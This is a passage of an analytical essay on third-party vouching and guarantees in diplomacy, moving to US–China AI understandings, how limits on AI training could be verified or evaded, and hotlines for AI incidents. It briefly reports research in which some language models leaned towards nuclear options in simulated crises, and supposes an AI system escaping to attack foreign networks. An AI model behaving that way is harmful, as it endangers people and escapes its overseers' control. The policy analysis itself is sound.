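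Suppose a mediator's information suggests that the opponent will back down. If she says so and the listener believes her, the listener's best offer leaves it with 50, and she puts the chance of war at 20 per cent. If she lies and says the opponent is ready to fight, the listener will settle for about 42, and the chance of war drops to about 3 per cent. A mediator who cares only about peace will therefore warn of war whatever she believes. The listener knows this and ignores her, even when the warning is true.

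A mediator has a reason to be honest only if she wants the listener to keep more of the prize. If war would harm her as much as it would harm the listener, then under Kydd's formulas she must value the listener's share at least 78 per cent, and at most about 138 per cent, as highly as the listener does. Above that upper limit, she would hide a real danger to stop the listener from conceding anything.

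Kydd contrasts two warnings delivered by third parties. In 1982 Alexander Haig, the American secretary of state, sent an envoy to tell Argentina's ruler, Leopoldo Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." The warning was true, but Haig later admitted his sympathies were with Britain. In 1999 a Russian envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, went to Belgrade during NATO's bombing of Serbia, and a Russian source said Moscow had warned Slobodan Milošević to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously. Milošević accepted NATO's terms. Kydd thinks Milošević believed the Russians because they were on his side. But the bombing had been growing heavier for months, and Kydd notes that another scholar doubts both Russia's sympathy for Milošević and the importance of the invasion threat.

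These warnings were about an opponent's willingness to fight, but someone vouching for a client has to judge the client's willingness to comply. Kydd (2006) came closer to that problem in *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, finding that in a single encounter a mediator can build trust only if she cares about the issue, prefers a moderate outcome and doesn't stand to lose too much from conflict. Mediators who want only cooperation fail, as before, but so do those who favour one side. Sharing the listener's interests therefore helps less when both sides need reassurance, because an ally of one will have trouble convincing the other.

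### What the voucher stands to lose

A simple model shows how much a listener can learn from a voucher. Let *B* be what the voucher gains from a deal and *L* what it loses if the client cheats. If it thinks the client will comply with probability *c*, vouching is worth *B* − (1 − *c*)*L*. It will vouch only when

*c* > 1 − *B*/*L*

If *B* is 2 and *L* is 10, the third party vouches for its client only when it believes the client is more than 80 per cent likely to comply. If *B* and *L* are both 2, it will vouch even for a client that is almost certain to cheat, so the listener learns nothing from the assurance.

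In the table, *B* is 2 and the listener initially considers every chance of compliance from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely. The last two columns use the thresholds from the two versions of the assurance game.

| Voucher's loss if the client cheats | It vouches when the chance of compliance is above | Average chance once it has vouched | Enough for 7/8? | Enough for 2/3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 50% | No | No |
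| 4 | 50% | 75% | No | Yes |
| 6 | 67% | 83% | No | Yes |
| 10 | 80% | 90% | Yes | Yes |

Silence is informative too. If a voucher with 10 to lose declines to speak, the average chance of compliance falls to 40 per cent.

A voucher usually loses nothing unless the cheating is discovered. If the chance of discovery is *d*, the loss in the formula becomes *dL*. With *L* at 10, the 80 per cent threshold drops to 60 per cent when *d* is one half, and to zero when *d* is one fifth. A voucher's word is therefore least reliable on violations that are hard to detect, where a listener most needs help. *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, by Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, argues that democracies make more credible mediators because their news media are more likely to expose a deception, which in the formula means a higher *d*.

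The voucher must also know something the listener doesn't. Kydd points out that a state with a reason to bluff its opponent has the same reason to bluff a mediator whom the opponent trusts. A voucher that only passes on what its client says therefore adds nothing to the client's promise. The voucher needs its own intelligence about the client, or enough influence to change what the client does.

### Guarantees in civil wars

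A guarantor can help even if it knows nothing about the client. If it would raise a state's payoff for holding back alone from 0 to 5, the state needs to be only about 67 per cent sure that its rival will also hold back, down from 87.5 per cent. If the guarantor has only a 50 per cent chance of acting, the state needs to be about 82 per cent sure.

In *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, the political scientist Barbara Walter (1997) studied such guarantees in civil wars. She reported that negotiation ended 55 per cent of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 but only 20 per cent of civil wars. Civil war negotiations always succeeded when a third party agreed to enforce the terms, whatever the combatants' goals, ideology or ethnicity, and usually failed when nobody did.

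Her explanation is that rebels who make peace normally have to disband their army. Two states can sign a treaty and keep their forces, but a faction that has given up its weapons can no longer make the other side honor the rest of the agreement. An outside power can protect the faction while it is vulnerable.

Walter's later *Committing to Peace* argues that the factions need both protection and a guaranteed share of power in the first government after the war. Walter's *Designing Transitions from Civil War* finds that the parties carried out a settlement after almost half of all peace negotiations and returned to war after more than half.

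Guarantees may also have a perfect record because outside powers guaranteed only the settlements they expected to hold. Later work on peacekeeping gives some reason to doubt this. The political scientist Page Fortna found that peacekeepers tend to go to the harder cases and that peace lasts longer where they go. But Kyle Beardsley, who studied mediation in international crises, found that mediators often secure an agreement that holds for a while and then breaks down, especially when they have pushed the parties into it.

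It is also hard to say what counts as a guarantee. Rwanda's government and rebels made peace at Arusha in 1993, and the United Nations sent a force of about 2,500 to help them carry out the agreement. When the genocide began in April 1994, Rwandan soldiers killed ten Belgian peacekeepers, Belgium withdrew its troops, and the Security Council voted to cut the force to 270. If the UN force counts as a guarantee, the guarantee failed. Observers could reasonably exclude it as too weak, but if they judge a force too weak only after the agreement collapses, guarantees will succeed by definition.

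### Russia and Syria's chemical weapons

The disarmament of Syria involved all three roles. On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin struck Ghouta, a suburban area around Damascus. Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014* gives estimates of 1,144 to 1,466 deaths. The United States threatened to bomb the forces of President Bashar al-Assad. Russia, his main ally, proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September.

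Russia vouched for Syria, its client, by sponsoring the plan and speaking on Syria's behalf. The inspectors came from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Nobody gave a full guarantee. The Security Council resolved to impose measures if Syria failed to comply, but that would take another vote, which Russia could veto, so American bombing was the more credible threat.

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. An international operation shipped them out in 2014, and a crew on an American vessel neutralised the most dangerous ones at sea. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms that all the declared chemicals removed that year have since been destroyed, along with all 27 production facilities Syria declared.

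The inspectors never confirmed that Syria's declaration was complete. They raised 26 problems with it, some involving large quantities of possibly undeclared agents and munitions, and had resolved only seven by May 2026. John Kerry, the American secretary of state, was less careful when he said in July 2014 that the deal had got all of Syria's chemical weapons out. He was vouching for Syria's compliance, and his government, which had negotiated the deal, stood to gain if people thought it had worked.

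The attacks continued. Investigators found that jets dropped sarin and chlorine on Ltamenah in March 2017, and sarin on Khan Shaykhun that April, according to Army Times' *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition* (2026). A chlorine attack on Douma followed in April 2018. The United States answered the attacks on Khan Shaykhun and Douma with airstrikes, according to Flatoff's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026). Chlorine has many industrial uses, so Syria could have used it as a weapon without hiding a stockpile. Sarin has no civilian use, so the 2017 sarin attacks were much stronger evidence that Syria had kept or rebuilt part of its programme.

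Russia continued to defend its client, Syria. In November 2017 it vetoed an extension of the joint UN-OPCW investigation that had blamed Syria for the chemical attack on Khan Shaykhun. In 2021, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended some of Syria's rights under the treaty.

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let the inspectors in. They now had information on more than 100 suspected sites besides the 26 that Syria had declared. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. UN Geneva's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that some of the rockets were the type used in Ghouta and that the bombs matched those dropped on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun.

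In June Syria added a production facility, two storage sites, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents to its declaration. The convention's members restored its rights in July, and inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August, according to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), a transcript of a Security Council meeting that September. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) quotes the OPCW's head, Sabrina Dallafior, on the "important progress" of recent months. She also said that in early November a team had found more equipment that was probably for making or using chemical weapons.

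Russia still disputes who was responsible. Its delegate told the Council in September that armed groups had held much of the country during the war, that Islamic State had used chemical agents, and that the inspectors had not shown clear evidence against the old government. Islamic State did use chemical agents, and evidence from a war zone deserves scrutiny. But the rebels had no air force to drop the bombs, and the new government has handed over more than 100,000 documents, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*.

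The voucher model explains why Washington should have given little weight to Russia's word. Russia gained a lot from the 2013 deal, which kept the United States from bombing its ally. If Assad cheated, Russia could deny the evidence and block action in the Security Council. Inspectors did not find the hidden munitions until nearly 13 years later. Both *L* and *d* were small, so Russia would have vouched for Assad even if it expected him to keep some weapons.

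Russia's influence over Assad was more useful than its assurances about his compliance. Russia helped get him to admit inspectors, which American threats alone might not have done, and the inspectors' work removed 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that his forces could otherwise have used. The bargain was sound for Washington as long as it did not assume that destroying the declared stockpile had ended the programme.

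A complete account may never be possible, even with a willing government. Nineteen of the 26 problems were still open in September 2026. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo after Syria reported them, and Israel has bombed some of the old stocks. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told Flatoff's magazine that he did not expect "a 100-percent accurate declaration".

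### The Tehran Declaration

Brazil and Turkey had more to lose than Russia when they brokered a nuclear deal with Iran, because their leaders had staked their prestige on it. On 17 May 2010, after talks in Tehran with Brazil's president and Turkey's prime minister, Iran agreed to send 1,200 kilograms of low-enriched uranium to Turkey within a month. In return, it would receive 120 kilograms of fuel within a year for a research reactor that made medical isotopes. The International Atomic Energy Agency could station observers in Turkey to monitor the uranium.

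Turkey was therefore offering to hold Iran's uranium as well as vouch for Iran. While the uranium was in Turkey, other governments would not need to trust Iran's intentions for it. But it would remain Iran's property, and Turkey promised to return it on request if the other side broke the terms.

The United States, France and Russia had backed a similar swap in October 2009, when 1,200 kilograms was roughly three quarters of Iran's stock. By May 2010 Iran had about 2,400 kilograms, so it would keep half, roughly enough for one bomb if Iran enriched it further. It was also making a little over 100 kilograms a month, so it could have replaced everything it had sent away by the time the reactor fuel arrived a year later.

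Iran had also begun enriching uranium to 20 per cent in February 2010, saying it needed fuel for the same reactor. Enriching to that level takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. The swap would have removed Iran's stated reason for the 20 per cent enrichment, but the declaration did not prohibit it, and Iranian officials said on the day of the declaration that it would continue.

The United States announced the next day that the permanent members of the Security Council had agreed on a draft resolution imposing new sanctions. The Council adopted it on 9 June by twelve votes to two, with Brazil and Turkey voting against and Lebanon abstaining. That same day, the United States, France and Russia sent the agency their objections to the declaration.

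Brazil and Turkey had reason to feel misled. In April Barack Obama had written to Brazil's president that a transfer of 1,200 kilograms of uranium would build confidence, and had mentioned holding it in Turkey. But he had also written that he would keep pursuing sanctions, and American officials suspected that Iran had agreed to the swap to avoid sanctions. Defenders of the declaration said it would at least have removed half the uranium from Iran and opened the way to further talks. After the rejection, Iran kept all of it and had about 7,000 kilograms by late 2013, though the declaration would not have capped production.

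In the voucher model, a voucher can raise a listener's confidence that a client will keep its terms, but it can't make inadequate terms worth accepting. Washington objected mainly to how little Iran had promised, so it would still have had reason to refuse even if Brazil and Turkey had convinced it that Iran was certain to send the uranium.

### The Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads on its territory, though Moscow kept control of the launch codes. On 5 December 1994, in Budapest, the United States, Britain and Russia signed a memorandum with Ukraine on its accession to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The three powers reaffirmed that they would respect Ukraine's existing borders, refrain from using force or economic pressure against it, and not attack it with nuclear weapons. They also said they would seek immediate Security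 Council action if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, and would consult if questions arose about the commitments. Ukraine had sent the last warheads to Russia by June 1996.

Ukraine had wanted guarantees. American officials insisted on the English word "assurances" because they used "guarantee" for the commitment to defend NATO allies by force. They did not intend to make such a commitment to Ukraine and doubted that the Senate would approve one. Ukrainian and Russian each normally use one word for both ideas. According to Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who took part in the talks, the Americans therefore put on record that the Ukrainian and Russian versions carried the meaning of the English term.

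The United States and Britain promised only that they themselves would behave well. They did not vouch for Russia or commit to fighting it. Their refusal to give a guarantee was honest, and it was informative because a state that won't use that word in peacetime is unlikely to go to war later. Ukraine's negotiators knew they were not getting a guarantee. They signed partly because Ukraine also received fuel for its power stations, debt relief and American aid, and because keeping the weapons would have meant isolation and great expense.

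Russia seized Crimea in February and March 2014 and then backed an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine. Ukraine requested the consultations promised in the Budapest Memorandum. The Americans and British met Ukraine's foreign minister in Paris, but Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, who was also there, did not join them. Vladimir Putin suggested that a revolution had created a new Ukrainian state with which Russia had signed nothing. Other Russian officials claimed that the memorandum ruled out only nuclear attack, although its first two points cover borders and the use of force in general.

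Western governments responded with sanctions and, at first, mostly non-lethal aid. Five days before Russia's full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022, Volodymyr Zelensky again called for consultations and warned that Ukraine would otherwise have every right to believe the memorandum was not working. The day after the invasion began, Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution against it. The United States and Britain sent large quantities of weapons, which the memorandum did not require, but no troops.

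Even if the United States and Britain had vouched for Russia in 1994, Ukraine would have had little reason to rely on their word. They gained a great deal from the removal of 1,900 warheads, many of which could have reached the United States. A Russian attack on Ukraine 20 years later would harm them much less than it would harm Ukraine, and leaders who had not signed would have to deal with it. They also could not know much about what Russia would do under Boris Yeltsin's successors.

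Ukraine was in a similar position to the faction in Walter's theory that hands in its weapons before the rest of the bargain is secure. It gave up the warheads within 18 months, while Russia had to keep its side of the exchange indefinitely. Some historians doubt that Ukraine could have turned the weapons into a working deterrent, so it may have lost less by disarming than it seems. But after 1996 it had nothing left to withhold if Russia broke its word.

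When Ukraine and Russia negotiated in Istanbul in the spring of 2022, Ukraine asked for guarantor states that would be obliged to defend it. Russia wanted to be one of them, and its draft allowed the guarantors to act only if they all agreed. Russia could then have attacked again and vetoed the response.

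## Unverified assurances between governments on AI

No third state is strong enough to guarantee a promise between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, so each has to decide for itself whether to trust the other. Their leaders reached three understandings on AI between November 2024 and November 2026. None of them limits what either country may build or gives either side a way to check on the other.

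### What the two governments have promised

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary made the same point. In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said the two countries had never made such a statement before. He saw no imminent risk that anyone would give a machine control of nuclear weapons, and called the statement a place to start.

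This promise is easy to believe because neither government wants a computer to start a nuclear war. The United States had already adopted the same policy on its own in 2022. But the leaders did not define human control, and a president who has ten minutes to approve a program's recommendation may control very little. War on the Rocks (2026) points out that AI can also distort the warnings and intelligence that reach the person who decides. It cites research in which some language models leaned towards nuclear options in simulated crises. It also cites a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the two countries in the spring of 2026. Both governments could keep their promise and still run these risks.

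The second understanding took several months. On 19 May 2026 the Chinese foreign ministry said that Xi and Donald Trump had agreed to hold government talks on AI, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Washington issued no statement of its own at the time, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Both governments published accounts after the two leaders met again in September. In its fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the United States announced a channel for "SI incidents" and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which used Trump's preferred name for AI. In its account, China said that the two countries "can continue their dialogue" and that AI must stay under human control.

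The announcement gave no start date for the channel. InfoCom, a Greek technology news site, noted that it also did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. A government might readily report that a company had lost control of a model, but it is unlikely to report the same about its own intelligence service. If one side reports nothing for a year, the other can't tell whether it had no incidents or didn't report them.

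The third understanding came out of a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He gave a narrower version in the same interview, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A drone that chose its own target would violate the first version but perhaps not the second. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes both statements.

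The Chinese account was more general. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls for coordination against safety risks and for AI to always remain under human control. Bessent was therefore partly vouching for China, and his statement alone does not bind China. According to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*, neither government had explained by 28 November how the understanding would work or how it would be monitored.

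| | Nuclear use, November 2024 | Dialogue and channel, September 2026 | Military decisions, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the governments defined | The decision covered: using nuclear weapons | The topic and a date for the next exchange | Nothing beyond Bessent's two wordings |
| What the other side can observe | Almost nothing | Whether officials meet and answer calls | Almost nothing |
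| What is missing | A meaning for "human control"; checks | A list of incidents; a duty to report; a start date | A meaning for "major" and "involved"; an agreed text; checks |

Trump also announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them.

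### Whether either side wants to slow down

In September 2026 the heads of the American AI companies Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development of the most advanced systems. Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). Later that month he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". In CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he puts the American lead at a year or more and says he doesn't want to open American work to China.

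Beijing objected to the motives behind the call. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued for cooperating with China on the pace of development while continuing to limit sales of advanced chips to it. A foreign ministry spokesperson, quoted in Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), said that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" served no one. The state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society described China's difficulty more mildly, asking what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricts China's access to computing power. Washington tightened those restrictions again three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

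China has reason to be wary of a pause, as Reagan was of a nuclear test halt in 1985. An equal pause would keep the follower in second place even if the leader honored it. Trump's September remarks describe a prisoner's dilemma. Governments with those preferences would not pause even with perfect verification.

But their preferences may be changing. In November Trump said the problem with superintelligence was that "it may be too super". A leader who fears losing control of the technology has a reason to value mutual restraint for its own sake, which moves the contest towards an assurance game. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, argues that efforts to keep AI under control are mainly short of time, and that the two countries could gain time by acting together. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, sees concern about safety growing among AI developers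 in both countries. However, neither government has yet offered even a conditional pledge to slow down.

### What an outsider could see

Suppose a government promised to limit the training of new models. Training a large model requires running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, with a building to house them, a power supply and a lot of cooling. Researchers measure the computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. California's 2025 law on advanced AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

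The table assumes chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip. It also assumes they run at 40 per cent of that speed and draw 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling.

| Chips | Power | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Time for 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 9½ months | 3 days |
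| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 8 years | 29 days |
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | 500 years | 5 years |

A 140-megawatt site needs its own substation and rows of cooling equipment, which a satellite can photograph, while a 1.4-megawatt site could fit inside an ordinary factory. An outsider therefore has a good chance of finding the facility behind a run of 10²⁶ operations but a poor chance of finding one that stays at 10²⁴. Newer chips do more work for the same power, so both visible and hidden sites become more capable.

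Finding a data centre does not show what it is used for. The same chips that run a model for customers can train a new one, and switching takes a change of software. Russia would need months to load extra warheads on its submarines, but a country with large data centres could start a forbidden training run within days without changing how the buildings look from above.

Chip sales are another source of evidence. When American companies supply a country's chips, their sales records show roughly how many it has. Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they may still buy, because China is building up its own supply. As that supply grows, American sales records will reveal less each year about how many chips China has. The restrictions on chip sales may slow Chinese development, but they also leave Washington knowing less about it.

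As training methods improve, developers need less computing, which leaves even less for other governments to observe. If researchers halve the computing needed for a given result every year, a country that keeps to a cap of 10²⁶ operations can do after three years what would once have taken eight times as much. A developer can also train a cheap model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. This uses far less computing than building the original model, so a limit on large training runs would barely restrict it. American security agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on a large scale, which China's commerce ministry called groundless.

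The two governments have made promises about how armed forces use models, which are some of the hardest AI promises for an outsider to check. A finished model fits on a few storage drives, and a military can run it in secret on its own computers.

### How inspectors might check a limit on training

Researchers have proposed ways to verify more with the other side's cooperation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, drafted an agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the training limit, so a small unmonitored cluster could do little harm unless its owner linked it to many others.

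Each party would begin by declaring how many chips it has and where they are. Inspectors would compare this list with the output of chip factories and with serial numbers on the racks. This check is only as accurate as the production figures. If factories made a million chips, give or take 5 per cent, and a country declares 960,000, the missing 40,000 fall within the margin of error. By the table's figures, those 40,000 chips could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 72 days.

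Inspectors would then have to find out what the declared chips are doing. One method is for the developer to save copies of the model at regular points during training and publish a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each one, as UNIDIR's hypothetical state does with its silos. An inspector randomly picks some of the stretches of training between copies and reruns them on trusted machines. If the developer has lied about 5 per cent of ten thousand stretches, checking 50 would expose at least one lie about 92 per cent of the time. The check covers only declared chips. It also requires the developer's data and code, so the inspector has to work in a sealed facility from which only the verdict can leave.

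Special chips could do some of this automatically by recording their own work in a form the owner cannot alter. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 interviews with experts, describes six layers of checks. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people. The layers are meant to back each other up, so that a cheat who defeats one still has to get past the others. This works only if the layers fail independently, and a secret data centre with undeclared chips would escape all three hardware layers.

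Inspectors on site can fill some of the gaps with simpler methods. They can count machines, read electricity meters and check whether cables link enough chips for a large run. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that many of the ideal technical solutions are not yet feasible but that on-site access can often substitute for them. Such access is also what rivals are least willing to give, because of the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe. A visitor who learns how a company arranges its chips may learn how to copy the arrangement or where to attack it.

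People who work on a secret project can also reveal it. If 200 people know about a project and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 87 per cent. With 50 people, it is about 40 per cent. The 1 per cent figure is doubtful, especially in a country that punishes disclosure severely. No defector exposed the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme until 17 years after the ban. If AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people will know enough to report anything.

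Researchers differ on how soon verification could work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* finds the approach promising but says that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the devices. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report led from Oxford, is more hopeful and concludes that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology, though some would require large investments first. Scher and colleagues think the agreement they propose would be technically sufficient if it began today, but that better training methods could undermine it and that the political will is absent.

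The most recent of these studies is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a Safe AI Forum paper published on 24 November 2026 by Chinese and Western authors (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They first ask how to turn a broad aim into a claim that somebody can check, such as "this data centre ran no training job above 10²⁴ operations in March" rather than "AI must stay under human control". They then sort verification methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. They write that the methods "vary in maturity" and need more research and testing, and that the two countries still have to find arrangements both would accept. The main proposals in this field have had little or no trial between rivals.

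### How quickly a violation has to come to light

In the repeated game described earlier, a state with a discount factor of 0.9 complies with a limit if its rival would respond within six periods of a violation. That result assumes that cheating brings the same extra gain in every period and that discovery ends the advantage, and both assumptions fit missiles better than AI.

A developer that trains in secret can use each model to build the next, so the gain may grow for as long as nobody notices. If the extra gain of 2 is multiplied by *g* each period, restraint pays when

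1 + δ*g* + … + (δ*g*)ᵏ⁻¹ ≤ δᵏ / (1 − δ)

This is the same as the old condition when *g* equals 1. The table shows what happens when the gain grows or when the cheat keeps part of its advantage after discovery.

| Change | Longest lag at which restraint pays |
|---|---|
| None | 6 periods |
| The extra gain grows by 25 per cent each period | 4 |
| The extra gain grows by 50 per cent each period | 3 |
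| The extra gain triples each period | 2 |
| After discovery, the cheat still gets 2 instead of 1 | 3 |
| After discovery, the cheat still gets 3 | No lag is short enough |

The last row is the troubling one. An illegal battleship takes years to build and is useless until finished, so the other side has time to notice it in the dockyard. A training run of 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 chips takes 29 days, after which the developer can copy and hide the model. If the model alone leaves the cheater as well off as mutual restraint would, the threat of later punishment does not deter cheating. Inspectors would have to catch the run before it ended, so an annual visit or a twice-yearly exchange of figures would come too late. They would need nearly continuous monitoring, which is also the part of the proposals that depends most on untested equipment.

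China would have more to fear from late detection of cheating than the United States would. Suppose both sides stop when the United States is one year ahead, which is Trump's lower figure. If China then cheats at the normal pace for six months before the United States finds out, and American developers take three more months to restart, the lead shrinks from twelve months to three. If the United States instead cheats at that pace for nine months, its lead grows to 21 months. China may also find detection easier, since American companies publish more and American employees talk to reporters, but these sources are an uncertain substitute for access.

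### Whether checks have to come first

One response is to refuse any limit until there is a way to check it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that one-sided restraint could put a state at a strategic disadvantage. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, in the newsletter amodo, argues that the right verification tools would let both countries slow down "without having to naively trust one another". It reports that leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support work on such tools. The arithmetic supports demanding verification for a cap on training, because a government that needs 87.5 per cent confidence in its rival can't get it from a promise about work it cannot see.

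Other researchers would begin with confidence-building measures, which do not restrict capability. These are voluntary steps, such as hotlines and advance notices, that make rivals less likely to misread each other. War on the Rocks counts the September 2026 agreement among these measures and argues that arms control for AI is a poor prospect for now, because AI has so many civilian uses and neither country knows what it would be giving up.

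These measures can work between governments that distrust each other because a false message does limited harm. Suppose China warns that one of its AI systems has escaped and is attacking foreign networks. If acting on a true warning would help the United States five times as much as acting on a false one would hurt it, the United States should act whenever the warning is more than 17 per cent likely to be true. The sender also has a reason to be honest, since it wants help or at least to avoid blame for a deliberate attack.

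The Cold War record is fairly encouraging. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and the United States used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to avoid miscalculation. A 1972 agreement reduced dangerous encounters between their ships. In 1987 the two countries added centres for exchanging notices about nuclear risks, and in 2013 they extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. In October 2016 Barack Obama used the hotline to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

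But such measures are easy to drop. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information on its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. War on the Rocks argues that even a lapse like that has some value, because a sudden break from routine warns neighbouring states. It also cautions that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself. Successful talks might persuade the public that the two governments have the larger problem under control when they have not begun to address it.

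Several proposals would make the current dialogue more substantive. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* outlines a coordinating group with technical, industry and cybersecurity officials under it, modelled on existing talks about encounters at sea. The plan includes a joint review after each incident, which would help with the silence problem because each side would have to explain incidents that the other had noticed. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) proposes official talks on military uses of AI that build on the 2024 nuclear statement. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, recommends "AI safety in parallel", which he presents as modest and pragmatic. This needs less trust than any bargain, because a government benefits from making its own systems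 safer whether or not its rival does the same.

Bessent's plan for the dialogue is somewhat like this. He said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests would reduce the risk of accidents in both countries. They would also begin to give both governments the definitions they would need before they could check anything.

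The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because they are mostly talking about different promises. Governments can start an alert line without inspectors, but they cannot safely start a cap on training that way. The main disagreement is about how much time there is. It took 24 years to get from the hotline to the risk reduction centres, and if AI advances as fast as the companies' leaders expect, trust built that slowly may come too late to matter. Rivals could begin building trust and developing verification at the same time by working together on the tools for checking compliance. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider verification methods among the more suitable subjects for joint research, and Shih and colleagues discuss how to make such research trustworthy to both sides. The joint Soviet-American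 experiment of 1988 served much the same purpose for limits on nuclear tests.

### States outside a two-party deal

Even a well-verified agreement between the United States and China would leave other countries free to train any model they liked. In July 2026 China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). A partner with cheap electricity could host a data centre where a Chinese company trained a model it had promised not to train at home, and American companies could do the same with their own partners. An agreement would therefore have to cover the computing that a country's companies control abroad as well as the computing within its borders.

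The United States has begun to regulate the use of data centres in third countries for its own reasons. Its rules of 16 November restrict the advanced chips that Chinese organisations can rent in foreign data centres. Four days later, Trump said he would not let American companies build data centres outside the United States. He meant to keep the industry at home, but if he carried out the plan, there would also be fewer foreign sites to monitor.

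A country working on its own would find it hard to catch up quickly. Advanced chips come from a handful of factories, which depend on machines that very few companies make. The United States and China together could deny an outsider most of what it needs. They could then enforce participation, a power that Barrett thought environmental treaties lacked. But they would have to act together, and while they compete, each has a reason to supply the countries that the other refuses.

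The members would still need a way out of the agreement if an outsider came close to their level. An outsider two years behind would catch up two years after the members stopped, or sooner if it could build on models others had already published. A release clause like the one in the naval treaties could free the members at that point, if it were triggered by something they could see, such as a new data centre above 100 megawatts. As in 1938, though, they would have to guess what the outsider was building inside the data centre.

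## Pledges by AI companies to keep to rules that others have not accepted

The American and Chinese governments are free to negotiate a limit on AI, but rival companies may break the law if they try. American competition law forbids competitors to agree to restrict output, and an agreement to train or release models more slowly could count as such a restriction. Even a public offer carries some legal risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, a printer of newspaper advertising inserts, of inviting its rival to collude, because its chief executive had told investors on a call how the two could end a price war. An AI company's offer to slow down if its rivals do is similar, though a court might be more lenient toward a safety measure. This is one reason AI companies have mostly made their promises separately, each in its own words.

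### Anthropic's pledge to pause

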